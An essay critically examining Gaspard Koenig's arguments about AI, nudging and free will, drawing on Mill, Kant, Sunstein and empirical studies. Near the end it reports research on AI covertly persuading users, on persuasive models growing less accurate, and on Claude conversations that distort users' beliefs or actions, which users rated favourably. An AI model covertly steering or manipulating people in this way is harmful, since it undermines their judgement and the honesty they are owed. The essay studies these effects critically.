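Koenig finds a precedent in the Lippmann colloquium of August 1938, where economists and philosophers, including Hayek, met in Paris to discuss a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann and what states must do to keep markets working. In a note to his prologue, he traces the liberal retreat from laissez-faire after 1929 to this meeting. He was more critical by May 2020, when he said the colloquium had brought back the state but had also opened the way to a utilitarian management of society and to the rule of experts, which fed the neoliberalism of the late twentieth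 century.

The two judgements are compatible, since a necessary reform can have bad consequences. The charge about experts fits Hayek poorly, since he spent much of his career attacking people who thought they knew enough to manage society. The second judgement also applies to Koenig's own revision of liberalism. If some voluntary acts are unfree, somebody has to decide which ones, and the obvious candidates are psychologists and civil servants.

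### Thiel, Socrates and Confucius

Koenig quotes Peter Thiel's remark that AI is communist, but gives it two different senses. In the book, he uses it to criticise centralisation, while with Napreenko he had in mind the utilitarian logic of his ladder example. These complaints are separate because a central system could serve each user faithfully, and a program on one person's laptop could be set to put the public first.

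Koenig asks in the prologue what difference remains between Google and the Chinese Communist Party if both use the same nudges for the same utilitarian ends. Hayek, who defined freedom as the absence of coercion, would have answered that the Party commands a police force. Koenig told Napreenko that engineers at the Chinese company Alibaba share data with the police and see nothing odd in it.

He traces the contrast between the two societies back to Socrates, who taught people to think for themselves and opposed authority, and Confucius, who served as an official and advised rulers on harmony. For a Confucian, he says, virtue lies in fitting into society, so AI suits China perfectly. He also says the two men lived at the same time, but Confucius died in 479 BC, some ten years before Socrates was born.

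A larger problem is that neither Confucius nor Socrates fits the role Koenig gives him. When a disciple asked how to serve a ruler, Confucius told him not to deceive the ruler but to stand up to him. Socrates refused to escape from prison, out of respect for the laws of Athens. Cheng explains in *Histoire intellectuelle de la Chine* that the figure of Confucius merged with the whole history of imperial China, so much of what people ascribe to him belongs to the empire. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale* distinguishes Confucianism from what it calls "Qin-style governance" backed by big data. The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BC through strict laws and harsh punishments, and according to tradition it burned Confucian books. If Chinese surveillance has an ancient model, the Qin are a better candidate than Confucius. Koenig's contrast also fails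 to explain why people in Paris and California, by his own account, pass through the turnstiles as readily as anyone.

### A lock on the door

Koenig's main remedy, a very liberal one, is for people to own their personal data as they own a house. He compares today's users to medieval serfs, who gave their lord much of their harvest in return for protection and the use of his mill. In 2018 a young Briton, Oli Frost, put ten years of his Facebook data up for auction on eBay. He received bids of up to 400 dollars but had to withdraw the offer because it broke Facebook's terms.

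Under Koenig's scheme, each person would set the terms for using his data in advance in a digital wallet, and websites would have to accept them. Someone might give his health data to researchers, sell his shopping data, and keep his location private, paying for the map service instead. Koenig prefers this to antitrust law because it builds competition from below, by giving people the power to withdraw. The scheme also means that no expert has to decide which choices are free, because each person sets his terms when he is calm and nobody is prompting him to click.

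Pierre Bellanger, the founder of the radio station Skyrock, had once supported the idea and gave two reasons for dropping it. The first is that hardly any data concern one person alone. A man's address book contains his friends' details. If shoppers sell their till receipts for a study that links certain purchases to colon cancer, an insurer can use the result against someone who never took part. Koenig answered that technology would make it possible to divide up shared data, so that each person in a group photograph could decide whether to be recognisable. That might work for the photograph, but it would not stop the insurer, who needs only the general pattern.

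Bellanger's second reason is that sales would end in monopoly. He relied on Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, n². One more user then adds (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1 units of value, which is 2,001 for a firm with a thousand users and 2,000,001 for a firm with a million, so the biggest firm can always outbid the rest. But the rule was meant for telephones and similar networks, where each newcomer can call all the others. A program that learns from records usually gains less from each extra record, so Bellanger's conclusion is weaker, though bigger firms still have an advantage.

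A member of the audience, the politician Julien Aubert, raised the different case of a lorry driver who sells his data and finds out years later that they were used to train the system that replaced him. Koenig had said that individuals are the best judges of how to use their property, whatever their education, and he flatly rejected the argument that the state must protect people from themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his doubts about consent. If an app can get someone to do anything, he can also be persuaded to sell his data cheaply. The wallet helps only if he thinks about his terms, and when Bellanger had asked people what they did with the new European privacy notices, they said they clicked OK.

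Data cooperatives may suit Koenig's purpose better than individual ownership. He belonged to one, myCo, whose members pool their data, share the income equally and have one vote each. This fits Tocqueville's view that citizens of a democracy are weak on their own and need associations.

### Neutral tools and central servers

Koenig also puts faith in decentralised tools. He told Napreenko that anonymous electronic payments could offer an alternative to state digital currencies, and he supported a proposal to protect cash in Austria's constitution. He uses such examples to argue that technology is neutral. He said the internet of the 1990s was open and libertarian in spirit before advertising and personalisation spoiled it. He thinks Elon Musk and the French critic of technology Jacques Ellul both wrongly believe that machines are inherently political.

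AI cannot be neutral if Thiel is right that it is communist. Koenig cannot reply that Thiel describes only present uses, which a society could change, because his own remark about competition rules this out. If AI works better for monopolies that pool everyone's data, it favours the centre before any government or company has decided what to do with it. Koenig can claim at most that societies remain free to refuse this advantage and accept the loss. This weaker claim fits his remedies, which he expects to make AI less efficient, and the example of early peoples who farmed for half the year. But it does not make AI neutral, because AI would still make one political arrangement easier than another.

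If the weaker claim is right, design matters most, and Koenig's instincts about design are less reliable. In spring 2020 he defended StopCovid, the French government's contact-tracing app, because it was voluntary and anonymous and its code would be public. He also congratulated the government on turning down help from Apple and Google. But the French app used a central server to work out who had been exposed, while Apple and Google's system did this on each person's own phone.

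## Why judgement and not welfare or efficiency

Koenig told Napreenko that his proposals would make AI less efficient, and that people will have to decide whether efficiency or freedom matters more to them. In his case for freedom, he objects that optimising software sacrifices one person for a greater total benefit and that it reaches decisions nobody has thought about, but he does not separate the two objections. Better software could end the sacrifices, which would resolve the first objection but not the second, because people could still be left with nothing to decide.

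### The person on the third rung

Koenig's ladder illustrates the complaint about sacrifice. Four of the five people move up two rungs and the other moves down two, which raises the average from 5 to 6.2. If all five had moved to the sixth rung, the average would be only 6, so anyone who cares only about the average must prefer the move that hurts one person.

Utilitarians count well-being, though, and rungs may be a poor measure of it. If the fall does more than four times as much harm as each climb does good, perhaps because people on the third rung go hungry, a utilitarian will also oppose the move. Otherwise he has to support it, and Koenig rejects trading one person's loss for other people's gains. The American philosopher John Rawls made the same objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A man may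 accept a painful operation for his own later health, but the person on the third rung gets nothing from the others' climb.

In Koenig's version, the five people decide on the move themselves, so the ladder doesn't support his complaint about deliberation. That complaint comes from his remarks about memorising routes.

### Where the apps send people

As his practical example, Koenig claims that navigation apps choose routes for the good of traffic as a whole. Ordinary apps do not do this. In *Algorithmes et régulation des territoires* (2019), published the same year as Koenig's book, Cardon and Crépel wrote that the algorithms behind platforms such as Waze optimise the service to the user and follow no collective norm. Arora and Kreidieh, who are engineers at Google, confirm this in *The power of collaboration* (2026), where they write that system-wide optimisation is "not yet present" in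 the leading navigation products.

Some researchers even criticise the apps for focusing too narrowly on each driver's own trip. In *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, Li and Duan (2025) prove that the routing policy common in Waze and Google Maps is short-sighted compared with the social optimum. For example, when drivers strongly believe that a road is hazardous, the policy sends too few of them down it to check whether it has cleared, although their reports would help later drivers.

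Google has, however, tried what Koenig describes. Arora and Kreidieh report a six-month experiment in ten large American cities, in which Google Maps switched from day to day between its normal algorithm and a modified one. The modified version steered trips away from roughly 100 congested stretches of road in each city and onto routes with similar travel times. It changed the recommendation for under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35% on all affected roads. Arora and Kreidieh do not say whether anyone told the drivers.

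Each driver probably lost little, since the alternatives took about as long. IEEE Spectrum's *Cooperative Route Planning Could Make Driving Slightly Less Terrible For Everyone* describes a plan that is closer to the ladder, because some drivers would spend a few extra minutes on the road so that most could save time.

Coordination can also help everyone at once. An article in L'Humanité (2023) describes drivers who travel from A to B through either C or D. One can reproduce its figures by assuming 1,000 cars an hour. The roads AC and DB are narrow, and each takes x/1,000 hours when x cars use it. AD and CB are wide and always take an hour. The cars divide evenly, so each trip takes 500/1,000 + 1 = 1.5 hours. Then the city builds a very fast link from C to D. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so every driver now goes A–C–D–B. Both narrow roads then carry all 1,000 cars, and each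 trip takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours.

The article distinguishes a "selfish" GPS, which finds the best route for its user in current traffic, from a "social" one. A social GPS would keep cars off the new link and get everyone home half an hour earlier. A driver whose app sent him through C could still cheat by taking the link, and would arrive in 500/1,000 + 501/1,000 hours, just over an hour. As Koenig says, the app would be denying every driver his best route, but every driver would be better off as a result.

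Nobody drops to the third rung here, but the complaint about deliberation still applies, because the drivers get home earlier without having weighed anything. However, drivers do not deliberate at red lights either. They stop because of a public rule that binds everyone, made by authorities they can vote out. A city that debated social routing before adopting it would meet much of Koenig's complaint. He has reason to accept this, since he told Napreenko that societies can discuss a technology openly and refuse it, as they did with human cloning. People have no chance to discuss or refuse a change to the map that is made without telling them.

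Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether Koenig's quarrel is really with utilitarianism, since AI could also serve dictators or, one may hope, free people. The question is fair, because Koenig titles a section of his chapter on nudges "A meta-utilitarian wind". But only his complaint about sacrifice depends on utilitarianism, since a GPS that served only its user's interests would still choose for him.

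### The best case for a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made nudges famous in their 2008 book *Nudge*. *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy* (Fritzen, 2023) retells their best-known example, a school cafeteria that puts apples at eye level so that pupils will eat better, but still offers chocolate at the same price. Sunstein later argued that objections to nudging in general have no force, in a passage that *The philosophic turn for AI agents* (Koralus, 2025) quotes at length. He reasoned that nudges are inevitable, because something has to be at eye level, and that many of them serve people's welfare or even their autonomy. He does rule out nudges with illicit ends, and he thinks officials owe citizens transparency.

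*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) extends the argument to Choice Engines, which would use AI to help people overcome missing information and predictable mistakes, including "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves. An engine might show a buyer tempted by a cheap car what its fuel would cost over ten years. Because people care about different things, Sunstein insists that they keep a high degree of freedom to choose, and he thinks personalisation would help an engine respect their differences. He admits that engines could also deceive or exploit people, and asks for legal safeguards. An earlier paper, *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025), suggests that engines might nudge consumers to take account of costs to others, or even require it. Requiring it would go beyond a nudge and bring back the social GPS.

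Koenig has to reckon with how much people would gain by letting software decide for them. Hospitals use software to match kidney patients with compatible donors among strangers, and searching the list himself would not make a patient a better person. A car that brakes for a child protects someone else, and the driver's right to make his own mistakes never included endangering others. People also have limited attention, and a program that compares forty insurance policies leaves them more of it for larger decisions. Koralus concedes a good deal of this. He writes that "autonomy without agency is impotent" and warns that people who refuse such help may become ineffective, especially if they compete with others who accept it.

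So losing some deliberation is often acceptable, and sometimes nothing of value is lost. Sunstein's case is weakest where the user has not yet decided what counts as a good result. Whether a kidney suits a patient doesn't depend on that decision, but whether a job is good does, since a job can pay well without fitting anyone's idea of a good life.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

Koralus denies that nudges are inevitable in any sense that would excuse them. An employer with a pension plan, for example, can enrol staff unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make them answer a neutrally worded question. The last option is a slight imposition but hardly a nudge. Psychologists also have to work hard to find large effects of wording, and one such effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they own, shrinks as they gain experience of trading. Sunstein counts even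 a sunny day or a steep hill as choice architecture. Koralus replies that this is like calling the uncharted Amazon garden architecture. He does not reject every default, but he thinks a government must justify a nudge as it would any other policy.

He also mentions researchers who found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If they are right, ordinary nudges do little good or harm, and Koenig has less reason to worry about pre-ticked boxes. But AI nudges may be different. Fritzen argues that they are more likely to manipulate people and treat them as children, and that they can influence the goals people form by slow reflection as well as their quick habits. She adopts the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy, in which an autonomous person, much like Koenig's free arbiter, can ask whether to accept or reject the reasons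 he is acting on.

In the Cosmos Institute essay *Brave New Nudge*, the institute's founder, Brendan McCord, challenges Sunstein on what an engine is supposed to correct. Someone might eat sensibly all day and then raid the fridge at ten at night. An engine that helps him must treat the snack as either a lapse or a pleasure he is entitled to, and McCord says the engine necessarily decides which. As the engine improves, deferring to it becomes more reasonable, so the user gets less practice in judging and falls further behind it.

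McCord overstates the point about who decides. A user could tell the engine to leave his evenings alone, much as Qloo's users could set their own criteria. But he must first know what he wants, and he may have learned that from the engine's earlier advice. Koralus would therefore build AI that asks its users questions, as Socrates did, instead of guiding them to an answer. This suits Koenig, who sees Socrates as the source of Western individualism, but the questions would be exhausting for users who only want something simple, such as a toaster.

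### Mill the utilitarian

McCord uses Mill against Sunstein by separating two arguments in *On Liberty*. The first is that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best, an argument that a well-informed machine could undermine. The second is that choosing develops the person who chooses, and no amount of information about that person can replace the act of choosing. Sunstein himself says that the words of *On Liberty* are about knowledge but its "music is romantic".

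Koenig could use the argument about development in the same way, but Mill was the most famous utilitarian of his century. In the first chapter of *On Liberty* he declines to argue from any abstract right independent of utility. He makes utility the final test on every ethical question, as long as it rests on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being". In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he ranks pleasures by quality as well as quantity, and thinks it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied.

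Koenig can therefore use Mill against a planner who counts only minutes saved or films enjoyed and ignores what the arrangement does to people's minds, but not against weighing gains and losses as such. Mill calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. It is good in itself, but other elements can outweigh it. If people who relied on an app developed better judgement than people who chose unaided, Mill would have to recommend the app.

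Fritzen thinks Kant and Mill both lead to the conclusion that autonomy has value in itself. Her argument from Mill assumes that individuals have a fundamental right to pursue a good life. If she means a right independent of utility, Mill had given up that kind of premise. He does defend rights in the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, as protections that society owes to everyone because nobody can live well without security. Such rights would protect the fifth person on the ladder from a serious fall, but not a commuter who loses three minutes for the sake of the traffic, since losing three minutes does not make anyone insecure.

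Kant offers firmer protection, because he forbids treating a person merely as a means to other people's ends. But in the traffic case he may side with the planner. In the network with the fast link, each driver acts on the principle of taking the route quickest for him, and when everybody acts on it, everybody arrives later. A driver who thought of himself as making a rule for all would choose the social route. But the driver would have to know about the rule and adopt it himself, so Kant would not approve of secretly adjusting the map.

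Koenig therefore needs Kant to rule out sacrificing anyone, but he still needs Mill for the cases of films and coast roads. He can hold both positions only if he gives up his general hostility to utilitarianism and objects instead to the versions that leave judgement out of their calculations.

### Can AI steer people unnoticed?

Since Koenig wrote his book, researchers have begun to test whether judgement really suffers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, gives some support to Harari's claim that machines can "hack" people. AI persuaded people better than debate champions did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so it can change what people do with their money as well as their stated opinions.

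Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has used her judgement, whoever made the argument. What matters is whether the argument was honest. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they packed their replies with factual claims, but that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A listener can weigh such claims as carefully as Koenig would like and still form a false belief.

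Koenig worries more about influence that people do not notice, but the best experiment on this counts against him. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21.

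The result bears mainly on Koenig's fear for the vote. A one-point shift could decide a close election, but it is far from a machine making up voters' minds for them. The experiment is less relevant to shopping or watching films, because a default can affect what people do without changing their opinions. Someone with no view about pension funds will stay in the one his employer picked, and a viewer may watch whatever film starts next without coming to believe it is good.

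### Do people lose the skill?

Koenig's warning that people lose a faculty they stop exercising has better support, though the evidence suggests that the loss depends heavily on how people use AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a program resembling ordinary ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. The Cosmos Institute essay cites these figures as early evidence for its argument but leaves out a second group, which used a version that gave hints designed with teachers instead of answers. Those students did 127% better in practice than students without AI, and the harm in the exam largely disappeared.

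A review by Stanford researchers suggests a similar but less clear pattern. Education Week (2026) reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that only 52 of the 1,686 papers they found could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This fits Mill's comparison of mental powers to muscles and counts against any claim that AI weakens the mind no matter how people use it.

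Adults learning something new seem to face the same risk. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for those who worked by hand. Developers who asked the assistant to explain its code or the concepts behind it did much better than those who had it do the work.

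Losing a skill one already has is closer to what Koenig fears. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot precancerous growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so the drop may have another cause, such as a change in workload. If the effect is real, a utilitarian has to count it too, because patients will suffer whenever the software is unavailable, but may still find that the AI saves more lives overall.

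All these studies concern a particular skill, and none tests whether people who get used to deferring to a machine when choosing a route also start to defer when choosing a career. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for years and measure decisions they had never handed over to a machine.

His remedy also faces a difficulty, because a person can evidently understand how AI works without knowing how much of an AI-assisted result is his own. A free arbiter is supposed to learn what influences act on him, but according to McCord's essay, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) found that people who knew more about AI judged their own AI-assisted performance less accurately.

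The most direct evidence on personal decisions comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users appear to have sent word for word, which is what Koenig objected to when Copilot offered to write his emails. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a company that wants satisfied customers has little commercial reason to prevent such conversations.
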